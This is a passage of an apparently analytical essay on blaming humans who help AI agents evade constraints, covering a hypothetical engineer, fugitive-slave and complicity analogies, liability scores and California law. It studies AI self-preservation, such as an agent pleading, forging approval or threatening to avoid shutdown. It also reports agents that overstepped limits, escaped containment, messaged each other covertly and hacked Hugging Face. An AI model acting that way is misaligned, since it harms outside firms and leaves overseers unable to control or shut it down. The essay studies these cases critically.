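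Sympathy is also a poor guide to which systems are being wronged. Schwitzgebel saw Honda's walking robot ASIMO perform at Disneyland and thought he would be very reluctant to shoot it, though he thinks it is no more conscious than a laptop. Long and colleagues note that we might fail to notice consciousness in an image generator or a trading program because neither is charming. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry that people will build human-grade AI that cheerfully sacrifices itself for them. Such a system would never ask for help. The systems that get help are therefore the ones that are good at asking for it, which may not be the ones that have been mistreated.

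### Lawful means and danger to others

The engineer could have gone to her manager or to the public before changing the agent's access. Companies sometimes listen, as OpenAI did when users protested over GPT-4o. According to Suleyman, in February 2026 Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 3, a model it was retiring, about its preferences. The model said it would like to keep sharing its reflections, and the company set up a blog for it.

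Suleyman, one of the best-known sceptics of AI consciousness, disapproves of the blog, but he also says that anyone with evidence of a conscious AI must disclose it publicly at once. So an engineer who had real evidence would probably do more for the agent by publishing it, even in breach of a confidentiality agreement, than by secretly extending one access window.

She might fairly answer that no court would hear a case on an agent's behalf and that the shutdown was an hour away, since the argument requires only that lawful means would come too late. But she still had time to refuse. The Tribune's *Will have disastrous impact on humanity* (2026) quotes Suleyman's complaint that Anthropic's constitution tells Claude to act like a "conscientious objector" if necessary. A conscientious objector refuses openly and does not work around the people in charge. An engineer can do the same, which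 might at least delay the shutdown until somebody had heard her out.

The requirement not to endanger others is probably the one real cases will fail most often. Suleyman thinks an AI system would be more dangerous if it believed humans were unjustly imprisoning it. Some scholars cited by Long and colleagues argue instead that legal rights for AI would make humans safer. Even if they are right, their argument supports a public policy and gives little support to one employee acting in secret.

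The risk to others should be small compared with the wrong, and the rescuer should have reduced it as far as she can. Requiring no risk at all would be too strict, since even breaking a car window to save a dog scatters glass. The engineer did badly by this standard. Keeping the agent running with its outside connections cut, if she could have done so, would have prevented both its shutdown and the outside firm's $1 million loss.

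### Helping fugitive slaves

The engineer can't claim to have practised civil disobedience, because she told nobody. Delmas defines civil disobedience as a principled and deliberate breach of law that is public, non-evasive, nonviolent and broadly respectful. The Freedom Riders of 1961, black and white passengers who rode buses together through the segregated American South, fit the definition. Mobs beat them, and national television showed the beatings in Montgomery. By November the federal government had integrated interstate travel.

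Other kinds of resistance cannot work in public. A review of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of people who helped runaway slaves reach Canada or the northern states. Their help had to be covert and evasive, which makes it "uncivil" in Delmas's terms. Delmas argues that uncivil disobedience is sometimes permissible and can even be a duty, on the same grounds that philosophers give for obeying the law, such as fairness and the duty to help people in danger. Hardly anyone now thinks that those who hid fugitives did wrong, so the engineer's secrecy doesn't by itself show that she did wrong. Schwitzgebel and Garza think that giving a psychologically human AI a lower moral status because it is legally property would be about as odious as doing the same to a human slave.

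Their claim is about an AI that is psychologically human, and the comparison with slavery is weakest on this point. Defenders of slavery could not point to any difference between themselves and the people they enslaved that would justify it, but the engineer's employer can point to several differences between her and the agent. It has no body, and its developers trained it on human writing, which is full of people pleading for their lives. It is reasonable to think these differences matter, though they may turn out not to.

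A fugitive who reached Canada was also no danger to the people there. The law the rescuers broke protected only a slaveholder's supposed property, whereas an AI agent's constraints often protect people with no ownership stake in it, such as the outside firm.

The rescuers' case also differs in what had already been tried. By 1850 campaigners had opposed slavery in print, in the courts and in Congress for decades, and that year's Fugitive Slave Law made it even easier to seize people. The debate over AI welfare is recent, and at least one large developer takes the issue seriously.

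The engineer may be sincere. But as Delmas notes, people can also resist a just law because they wrongly think it unjust, as officials and civilians did when they fought racial integration in the South. They may be as sure of themselves as people who resist unjust laws. A rescuer who acts in secret prevents others from correcting her if she is wrong.

### A thousand people with the same choice

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that acting alone can go wrong even when everybody means well. Suppose that several people could each do something irreversible, and that it would in fact be a mistake. Each estimates its value independently and acts if the estimate is positive. Only one of them has to overestimate it for the thing to happen, so the decision falls to the most optimistic person in the group. If each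 of *N* people has a probability *p* of making this error, the chance that at least one acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

Suppose 1,000 people each have an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to release an AI system. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If only five engineers have the credentials to release it, the chance is about 5%.

The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, but for AI systems they often won't be, because the same model may make the same plea to all 1,000 people. If there is a 10% chance that the plea persuades one person in ten, and otherwise it persuades nobody, each person's chance of error is still 1%, but the chance that anyone releases the system falls from near certainty to about 10%. The average number of people who wrongly act is still ten, but when the plea works, about a hundred people act at once,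 which may be much harder to contain.

The 1% figure also doesn't show how much people differ. A system that can choose whom to ask can start with the most sympathetic people. But someone who sees through its plea may warn the others.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. In one of their models, the true value of the act and each person's error in estimating it both vary by about one unit. If two people are able to act, each should do so only when the benefit looks greater than 0.54 units. With four people, the threshold rises to 1. Alternatively, a person can follow their slogan, "comply in action, defy in thought", by deferring to an existing institution or a majority vote while still thinking that the others are wrong.

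Holding back does less harm than it may seem to, because if a release would be right, others with the same access will probably see that too, and one over-cautious person won't prevent it. This argument is weaker if the engineer is the only one who knows about the agent, or if everyone else is reasoning the same way.

One objection is that some people were right to act alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most people with his security clearance would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and the forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession against them. One reply from Bostrom and colleagues to the objection is that the vote should perhaps include everyone the decision affects, and the public might well have sided with Ellsberg.

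That reply doesn't help the engineer. Her decision also affected other firms, which would be unlikely to have voted to let the agent run. She could say that if the agent is a moral patient, it should also have a vote. But one vote would not change the result, and giving votes to software raises other problems. Schwitzgebel and Garza, for example, imagine an AI that splits into a million copies for an election and merges again the next day.

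The curse is also much weaker when the facts are plain. If each of the 1,000 people had only a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance of any wrongful release would be about 0.1%. The engineer was guessing whether the AI could suffer, while people who helped fugitive slaves knew that the fugitives could, so she had more reason than they did to let somebody check her judgement.

### Saving a companion

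Many people who want to save an AI system never face these problems. International Business Times' *Redditors Who Believe They Are in Relationships With AI Launch Petition* describes a campaign in April 2026 to stop Anthropic from retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5. One user wrote of still grieving for an earlier model. Whatever one thinks of these relationships, petitioning doesn't help an AI evade its constraints, because it asks the people entitled to make the decision to change it.

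Rebuilding a companion elsewhere is usually just as innocent. In July 2026 the Chinese platforms Doubao and Qwen announced that they would end a feature for creating customised characters. Ginger River Review's *Big Tech Pulled the Plug. They Downloaded Their Lovers* describes users who tried to save their characters before the feature closed. A woman called Mengmeng had written a character who helped her recover from a manipulative boyfriend, and she prepared to move him to another company's model, where that company's limits would apply. A widower made a screen recording of his own conversations with a character based on his late wife.

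The closures coincided with new Chinese rules that require such platforms to guard against emotional dependency. That duty falls on the platforms, including whichever one a user moves to, and it mainly protects the user. Even if a user who rebuilds her companion is defeating a safety measure, she puts nobody else at risk, though she may be mistaken about her own good.

Another user, Xiaoran, decided to say goodbye. She had come to think that she couldn't bring back the companion she had known, and that moving the old conversations to a new model would somehow contaminate them. Her doubt matters for the rescue argument because moving a companion comforts the user but doesn't rescue anyone if the rebuilt companion is only a new system playing the same part.

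An employee who secretly copies a retired model onto a private server might also call it preservation, but her case is different because the company controls who may have the model, and the copy would run without the company's monitoring and possibly without its refusal rules. Even if she only wanted to talk to it, she would have created a system that nobody else could supervise or switch off. Whether such an act is justified depends on whether the safety limits survive the move and whether the people entitled to set them have agreed, not on the person's love for the system. James had no such agreement for his secret plan to free ChatGPT, and the safety limits would not have survived if the plan had worked.

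### Acting on a mistaken justification

If the agent feels nothing, the engineer has at most an excuse. As with James, the excuse's strength depends on how reasonable her beliefs were and on whether her act would have been right if they had been true.

Schwitzgebel and Garza describe a passenger who sees the robot ASIMO and a stranger fall overboard. The robot cries that it is dying. The passenger believes it and saves the robot, and the stranger drowns. If the robot had been a person, the passenger could have saved either of them without doing wrong, so a reasonable mistake would excuse him almost entirely. He had seconds to decide, and the robot was very convincing. But if he had spent a month on the ship with the robot and ignored the crew's explanation of how it worked, we would blame him a good deal for the stranger's death.

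The engineer is more like the passenger who had a month, because she had time to ask someone who understood the agent. Instead, she relied mainly on the word of the party that stood to gain. The more harm a mistaken rescue could do, the better the evidence a rescuer needs. Her concern for the agent is admirable, but it would excuse her more if she had tested her belief.

Her belief does little to excuse the damage. Even if the agent really was suffering, she would not have been justified in leaving it running unsupervised for two days with access to other firms' systems. Sheltering a runaway patient would not justify giving him the keys to the neighbours' houses either.

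A more careful engineer could have acted on the same belief and deserved almost no blame. Suppose she had evidence beyond the agent's own word, her manager had refused to listen, and the shutdown was an hour away and would have deleted the only copy of the agent. She kept it running but cut every outside connection, and she told the company's safety team within minutes. If the agent turned out to feel nothing, her employer would have lost only some electricity and the time spent in a meeting.

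## Dividing responsibility between the helper, the AI system and its developer

The engineer who cut the agent off from outside networks bears little responsibility for the outside firm's $1 million loss. The engineer who left it connected for two days bears more, but she can say that she neither built the agent nor chose the firm's records as its target. The company that developed the agent can say that nobody there told it to touch those records. Both claims may be true even though the firm was harmed.

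### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which nobody seems to meet the conditions of responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. Manufacturers normally answer for defects in what they make, but a machine that learns may do things its manufacturer could neither predict nor prevent. According to *Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023), Matthias thought society had to either ban such machines or accept harms that its usual practices of blame can't deal with. Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He thought it would be unfair to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the weapon itself for a war crime the weapon committed.

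In a true responsibility gap, an investigator who knew every fact would still find nobody to blame. Uncertainty about whom to blame is a different problem, and *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was already unstable. Several people clearly deserved some blame, but it was hard to work out how much each deserved.

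Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that people who use a machine, knowing that it may go wrong, accept responsibility for what it does. They call this a "moral gambit". Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object that a holidaymaker who knows her plane might crash is not responsible for her own death if it does. The objection shows that knowing about a risk isn't enough to make a person responsible, but it doesn't excuse people who impose an unreasonable risk on others, such as someone with epilepsy who drives anyway.

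Other philosophers suggest that somebody senior, such as a general, should agree in advance to answer for whatever the machine does. Victims would then have someone to claim from, but volunteering to take the blame doesn't make a person deserve it.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think the problem arises only if we forget that machines have no right to act freely. People have that right because they can respect it in others and be blamed when they don't. A machine can neither respect that right nor be blamed, so a user who sets one to work lends it her own freedom of action and is responsible for how it uses that freedom. The engineer is not a user in this sense because the agent was not pursuing her goals. But she gave it two more days of freedom that she had no right to give, which hardly makes her less responsible than a user.

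Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish having to answer for a harm from deserving blame for it. In their example, a researcher lets an AI agent handle her correspondence, and it sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. Even if she did nothing wrong, she must explain what limits she gave the agent and why she thought they were adequate. The agent's deployer and supplier have their own duties, so several people may have to answer for the harm. This gives the victim someone to question, but it doesn't fully meet Matthias's worry, because all of them might have good answers.

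Perhaps that would not be so bad. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that a programmer can stop a fault from recurring even if no one deserves punishment, and that we can honour a dead soldier with a funeral even if we never find a culprit. A firm that has lost $1 million may care more about getting the money back than about whether anyone was wicked.

### What a helper changes

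When someone knowingly helps an AI system evade its constraints, there is often a person to blame for the evasion. The paid engineer kept the agent running, did so freely and knew she had no authority to do it, so she is to blame however unpredictable the agent was.

Blame for the damage is harder to assign because it depends on what she could foresee, though she did not need to foresee this particular loss. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a person who sets off in a self-driving car cannot know when or where it will crash, but ought to know that it could hit a cyclist. Similarly, anyone who leaves an agent running with access to other firms' systems ought to know that it could copy or damage their data. If the agent had instead spent the two days persuading a stranger to leave his wife, she could more plausibly say that nobody would have foreseen it. A knowing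 helper can therefore be to blame for the evasion even when nobody is to blame for its consequences.

The same chapter compares such users to an officer who gives a child a gun, and the child then kills civilians. The officer is to blame for the killings, just as the zookeeper who unlocks the tiger's cage is to blame for what the tiger does.

The deceived engineer isn't to blame, because she lacked the knowledge that blame requires. If a colleague forged the approval, he is to blame instead. If the agent forged it, blame depends on whether the people who built and ran the agent should have guarded against forgery. They probably should have if one unsigned email was enough to postpone a shutdown. But if they took every reasonable precaution, and the forgery would have fooled a careful person, there may be nobody to blame.

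Blaming an engineer who was threatened into helping only partly closes the responsibility gap. When a human blackmailer forces someone to do wrong, he takes on at least as much blame as we spare his victim. But if an AI system makes the threat and cannot bear blame, the blame we spare the engineer may fall on nobody.

Krook tried to measure the legal gap by counting who would be liable in five scenarios where an AI agent commits or organises a crime. In one the agent exceeds its instructions, in another the user sets out to commit a crime, and in another nobody can identify the user. For each scenario he asked whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired worker would be liable, which gave 20 outcomes. The party was clearly liable in only one, that of the user who meant to commit the crime. In ten, liability depended on matters such as what the person knew, and in nine the party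 was not liable.

These figures describe Krook's own scenarios, so they don't measure how often real crimes would go unpunished. They also make the gap look wider than it is. Five of the nine "not liable" outcomes are for the AI agent, which Krook never counts as liable, and a scenario leaves a gap only if all four parties escape liability. In every scenario, the hired worker's liability depends on their knowledge. For example, when an agent exceeds a lawful instruction, Krook clears the user, the agent and the developer, so whether anyone is liable depends on what the worker knew.

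### Whether the agent can bear blame

The gap would be easier to close if we could blame the AI system itself. On a capacity-based view, we can blame only a being with certain inner capacities. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* says that one of these is the ability to be affected, physically or mentally, by other people's reactions, since there is little point in directing anger or punishment at something they can't affect. This ability isn't enough by itself, because a dog can feel pain, but we don't hold it responsible for knocking over a vase. The chapter concludes that holding today's machines responsible would be absurd, though it doesn't rule out machines that could one day feel something.

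On a functional view, a system's responsibility depends on how it works and behaves, whatever it feels. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke quote Daniel Tigard, who thinks AI systems should "suffer the consequences" of harmful behaviour because they might learn from them. Christian List's suggestion that a moral agent must recognise and respond to moral reasons could also be read as a functional view.

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 provide some evidence about how to divide responsibility. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. One agent noted that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and might be risky, but weighed this against the goal of finding a solution. Another wrote that it should not do real harm to an outside company, and paused. A third agent then posted a message telling it to go, with a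 six-minute deadline.

If a person had written these notes, we would say that he knew better. A functional view gives us some reason to say the same of the agents, because they identified the right objection and it made at least one of them stop for a while. But it is doubtful that they could respond to moral reasons in general. A system that weighs "this would harm an outsider" against "this might earn a better score" may be treating both only as predictions about what its instructions allow, and the notes don't settle whether the agents were doing this. The notes hardly matter on the capacity-based view, because they don't show that anything could hurt the agents.

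Even if an agent could deserve punishment, it would be hard to know what to punish. Krook notes that if we punish a single conversation, the user can open another. Punishing the whole model would also punish all the copies that did nothing. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and restricted researchers' access to it. That was a sensible way to protect people, whether or not the model deserved it.

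For now, then, the agent probably can't bear any of the blame. The functional view leaves more room for doubt about future systems.

### Whether the agent's choice breaks the chain

The engineer might argue that the agent's choice of target came between her act and the damage, so she is not responsible for it. Lawyers call such a choice an intervening act. *Causation in the Law* (1959), the classic study by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, gives the example of a man who throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If an ordinary breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to go out and a second man deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused it.

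Hart and Honoré thought that a later act breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and the harm if a human being does it freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the circumstances. An act by a child or by someone who has been tricked usually doesn't. An AI agent that studies its options and picks a target is less like a natural event than most machines are, and in a loose sense it acts deliberately. But it isn't human, and few people would call it free in the sense that lets us shift blame from an earlier actor to a later one. Shifting blame to the agent would also be pointless if the agent can't bear it.

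Even if we treated the agent as a person, the causal chain might still hold, because some duties exist to prevent other people's deliberate acts. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out for wallpaper and left a client's front door unlocked, and a thief stole her jewellery. The thief acted freely, but the English Court of Appeal held the decorator liable because the reason for locking the door was to keep thieves out. If the company scheduled the shutdown because the agent had been probing other firms' systems, the engineer is in much the same position as the decorator.

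The developer can use the same argument against the engineer, admitting that its safeguards were weak but saying that she freely and knowingly let the agent carry on. This is a serious argument if she did it for money. It fails if she was deceived, because her act was not informed, and it is weaker if she was threatened, because her act was not fully free. Even if she acted for money, the argument is weak if the missing safeguard was meant to stop employees from misusing their access, because the developer was responsible for preventing that misuse.

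Krook expects developers to say something similar when users get around a model's safety rules. He compares this to American product liability law, under which a claimant has to show that nobody substantially altered the product after it went on sale. But he adds that a developer's own tests could count against it if they showed that the product could be used for the crime and the developer built in no protection.

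### Blame is not a fixed sum

Michael Zimmerman argued in "Sharing Responsibility" (1985) that several people can each be fully to blame for the same harm. If a man is beating up a stranger and a second man joins in, both can be fully to blame for the stranger's injuries. On this view, the developer's blame does not reduce the engineer's, although she may feel that it does.

This seems right, and it applies to the engineer and the developer even though they did different things. The engineer sold access she had no right to sell. The developer, let us suppose, supplied an agent without a simple check that would have stopped it from altering other companies' data. The missing check doesn't make the engineer's sale any less wrong.

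On Zimmerman's view, other people's conduct can still affect how much blame she deserves. If she reasonably believed that the developer had included the check, she took what seemed to her a smaller risk, and she deserves less blame for the damage. She also deserves less if a manager had told her to do as the agent asked, because she was under more pressure. In both cases the reduction depends on her own knowledge or freedom, and it would be the same if nobody ever blamed the developer or the manager.

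Even if some future AI agent could be fully to blame for wrecking the records, the person who knowingly released it from its constraints would be no less to blame than she is now.

### Feeling less responsible

When a machine is involved, people may feel less responsible than they are. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations, such as bad weather. Each situation offered six possible actions on screen. Depending on the group, an AI system let people choose from all six, or greyed out the unsafe ones and left four, two or one. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever anyone chose. The participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they and others were.

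People with a single option felt less responsible than everyone else. Those with two options felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a small choice seems to have been enough to make people feel more responsible. The study is less clear about the AI's responsibility, because its abstract says that ratings did not differ between groups, but its results report a significant difference between people with one option and people with six.

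Any participant could also reject every action on the screen, but this couldn't save the drone, and people did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. The engineer had a much better option. If the agent had shown her only a button to approve the extension, she could have left it alone and the shutdown would have gone ahead. She might honestly say she felt she had no choice, even though she could have refused. The experiment was about people's sense of their own responsibility in a task with no real victims, so it doesn't show how much others would blame her or how much blame she deserves.

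Machines may also make it easier to act badly. In experiments that Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, people reported dice rolls and earned more for higher numbers. When they reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest. When they could hand the job to a machine and tell it how far to favour profit over accuracy, without having to tell a specific lie, fewer than one in five were honest.

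Those participants used a machine for their own ends, whereas the engineer helped one with its aims. Still, she had a similar comfort, because she only had to extend an access window, not touch the firm's records. That may explain how a fairly decent person could do it, but it is a poor excuse, because not having to see the harm was part of what made the bargain easy to accept.

### A score for the five engineers

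Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), suggest that we can assess helpers more systematically. They consider how bad the main wrong was, how responsible the helper was for her own act, how much she contributed and whether she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A much simpler score, which borrows some of these factors but is not their formula, would be:

blame = freedom × knowledge × contribution × badness

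This example uses invented inputs. Freedom, knowledge and contribution each run from 0 to 1. The evasion has a badness of 2 and the damage a badness of 8, so the highest possible total is 10. The engineer's contribution to the evasion is 1, because the agent would have stopped without her, and her contribution to the damage is 0.5. Her evasion score is her freedom times her knowledge that approval was missing, times 2. Her damage score is her freedom times her awareness of the danger, times 4 (0.5 × 8).

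| Engineer | Freedom | Knew approval was missing | Evasion score | Aware of the danger | Damage score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspicious | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Persuaded | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Threatened | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Paid | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |

The threatened engineer gets a high figure for awareness because the threat showed her that the agent was dangerous. Her total depends heavily on how much freedom the threat left her. If the figure for freedom is 0.8 instead of 0.5, her total rises to about 4.2 and she comes out more blameworthy than the paid engineer. Someone who thinks exposure of a secret is a minor threat would accept that result, but someone who thinks it could ruin her life would not, and the calculation can't settle how serious the threat was.

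Because the score multiplies its factors, a single zero makes the total zero. That is fair to an engineer fooled by a perfect forgery. If the forgery misspelt the director's name, we might give her 0.2 for what she should have noticed, which would bring her total to 0.4.

The persuaded and paid engineers get the same score, which seems wrong because the persuaded engineer was trying to help somebody. Adding Lepora and Goodin's remaining factor, shared purpose, would give her the highest score, for the same reason that Judge Hand's test made her the clearest accomplice. The score is more useful for showing which judgements we are relying on than for avoiding them.

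### When nobody helped

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, without any engineer extending their access. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws and had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents were looking for answers to the test. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected with such tests.

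OpenAI correctly describes the incident as evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The company can still be responsible, as a factory owner can be for a fire caused by bad wiring, depending on what people at the company knew and what they did about it.

Some OpenAI staff knew part of what the agents were doing. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The company rebuilt the service, blocked one of the routes the agents had used and resumed the tests. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not understand how much the agents had been communicating. Within days the agents were in Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July.

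As on the ferry, perhaps no single person knew enough to deserve much blame. The team that saw the warning signs may not have known that the tests would resume, and the leaders who resumed them did not grasp the warning signs. But a company can be at fault for failing to get knowledge to the people who need it, because it decides who has to tell whom. That seems a fair basis for holding OpenAI responsible, even if nobody wanted the attack or expected this victim.

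On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation.

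The complaint, which no court has yet tested, relies heavily on the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) quotes it as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times, but had publicly reported only 27. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

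On 20 September, an agent allegedly escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. If so, this may be more damaging to the company than the July attack, because by then it had seen what could happen.

OpenAI replied that it had investigated openly since the incident, and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. This may help to show that it was no more careless than its rivals, but not that the attack was unforeseeable, since a careful laboratory would plan for a problem that every laboratory has identified.

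Federal anti-hacking law punishes only intentional intrusion, and a legal researcher quoted in Hindustan Times' *Why the OpenAI escape is the most worrying AI mishap yet* thought that many of the legal questions would depend on what OpenAI knew or foresaw. The article adds that pleading ignorance will be harder next time than it was in July, a point that applies to every developer.

If a paid insider had let the agents out in the July case, she would have been to blame for that, but the company would still have failed to act on what its own team had seen in May.

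### The defence that the agent acted alone

In California civil cases, developers and helpers cannot argue in their defence that the AI agent did the damage by itself. The governor signed Assembly Bill 316, which rules out that defence (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025), and the law firm Baker Botts notes that it took effect on 1 January 2026.

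According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

So the law does not itself make anyone liable. A claimant must still prove a case, and the developer of the engineer's agent could still argue that nobody could have foreseen a forged approval, or that a corrupt engineer was mainly at fault. The first argument is close to the forbidden defence that the agent acted autonomously, and courts will have to decide when it is only that defence in other words. A sensible test would be whether the defendant can point to something specific, other than the agent's choice, that made this harm surprising.

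The rule probably applies to the engineer as well as to companies. She did not develop the agent, but by extending its access she arguably used or modified it. If so, she can't defend herself in a California court just by saying that the agent picked the records on its own. She can say that she had no idea it would go near another firm, if that is true.

The law mentions harm to the plaintiff, so it would fit a claim by Hugging Face better than the state's own suit. In both cases, OpenAI's best arguments would be about what it could have foreseen.

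### Splitting the $1 million

Several people can each be fully to blame for the outside firm's $1 million loss, but the firm can't collect more than $1 million in total compensation. Under comparative fault, a court divides the loss in proportion to each party's fault, so the shares must add up to 100%.

Suppose for simplicity that only the engineer and the developer might have to pay, that fault matches the scores above, and that the developer scores 2 for leaving out the check on other companies' data. If the engineer was paid, she has 4 of the 6 points and owes about two thirds of the loss.

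| Engineer | Her score | Developer's score | She owes | Developer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | 0 | 2 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Suspicious | 3.2 | 2 | $615,000 | $385,000 |
| Persuaded | 4 | 2 | $667,000 | $333,000 |
| Threatened | 2.6 | 2 | $565,000 | $435,000 |
| Paid | 4 | 2 | $667,000 | $333,000 |

The developer did the same thing in every row, and its score is always 2, yet it owes three times as much if the engineer was deceived as it does if she was paid. This is a defensible way to divide a bill, because the firm should be compensated in full even if one of the two parties it might sue is innocent. But it would be absurd to measure blame this way, because the developer's managers did not become three times as guilty when someone deceived an engineer they had never met.

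A real jury would not use a formula like this, and the law may treat threats and motives differently from morality. If the outside firm had left a server unprotected, the court could also assign it part of the fault, which would reduce the damages it recovers.

Giving the agent a share would be much harder to defend. If the agent scored 4, the paid engineer 4 and the developer 2, the agent would owe $400,000 but have no money to pay it. The engineer would owe $400,000 instead of $667,000, the developer would owe $200,000 instead of $333,000, and the firm would lose the remaining $400,000. Assembly Bill 316 lets defendants point to the fault of "any other person or entity", and a lawyer might argue that an AI agent is an entity. A court should reject that argument, because it would let defendants reduce what they owe by blaming the AI, a defence that the law abolished.

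## What should follow: blame, dismissal, damages or a criminal charge

The engineer could have to pay part of the $1 million. Her colleagues may also blame her, her employer may dismiss her, and a prosecutor may charge her. She would lose something different in each case, so these responses need different grounds and different amounts of proof.

### What each response requires

Private blame requires less justification than dismissal, damages or a criminal charge. A colleague who resents what the engineer did should have some reason to think that she had control and knew what she was doing. But no statute has to forbid what she did, and he can drop the resentment if he learns that somebody deceived her.

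A fair dismissal needs a reason connected with her job, though most American employers can lawfully dismiss someone without giving any reason. English law protects many employees against unfair dismissal. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), an employer who dismisses someone for misconduct must genuinely believe in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation, but the belief doesn't have to be correct. Taking away the engineer's credentials is milder and depends more on future risk than on blame. The persuaded engineer may deserve less blame than the paid one, but if she would do the same for the next agent that pleads with her, she should not have the credentials.

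To win damages, the outside firm would have to show that it suffered a loss and that the engineer probably caused it. In an ordinary negligence claim, it would also have to show that she owed the firm a duty of care and broke it. Courts measure care by what a sensible person would have done, even if the defendant did her best. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a farmer built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and left it there despite warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the cottages burned down. He argued that he had used his best judgement, but the court held that this was not enough.

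A criminal charge has stricter requirements than blame, dismissal or damages. The act must have been a crime when she did it, and the prosecution must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, including her state of mind. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that she knew approval was missing, a civil court can find that she knew, but a criminal court should acquit her of any offence that requires knowledge.

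So a person can owe large damages but deserve little blame. Suppose that, at the end of a fourteen-hour shift, the deceived engineer missed a misspelt name on the forged approval. Most people would forgive her, but a court could still find her careless and liable for a large loss. In practice the firm would probably sue her employer, since employers generally have to pay for what their staff do wrong in the course of their work.

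A person can also be to blame without being legally liable. If the agent harms nobody, the engineer who thinks shutdown schedules are unnecessary is still to blame for the risk she took, but there may be no claim or charge to bring against her.

### Computer-misuse law

No existing law was written for people who help AI systems evade their constraints, but several could apply to them. The table shows how the main ones would probably treat the five engineers.

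| Law | Mental state required | Engineers it probably catches |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act: unauthorised access | Intention to get in without authorisation, or to go beyond it | None, if her own credentials opened the settings |
| Same Act: damage | Intention to damage, or an intentional break-in that recklessly causes damage | None |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, section 1 | Intention to get access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Arguably the paid, persuaded and threatened engineers |
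| Same Act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, with intention or recklessness about impairing computers or data | The same three, if they saw a serious risk to data |
| US criminal trade-secret law | Knowing theft or copying, meant to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and intending or knowing that it will injure the owner | None, unless she copies the agent |
| Breach of contract | Usually none | Possibly all five, depending on the contract |

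The Supreme Court read the American access rule narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a Georgia police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money had not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for a forbidden purpose. The paid engineer can make the same argument if her credentials let her change the agent's access. Her argument would be weaker if she had used a colleague's login. The Court left open whether a company policy alone can put part of a computer off limits, without a technical barrier.

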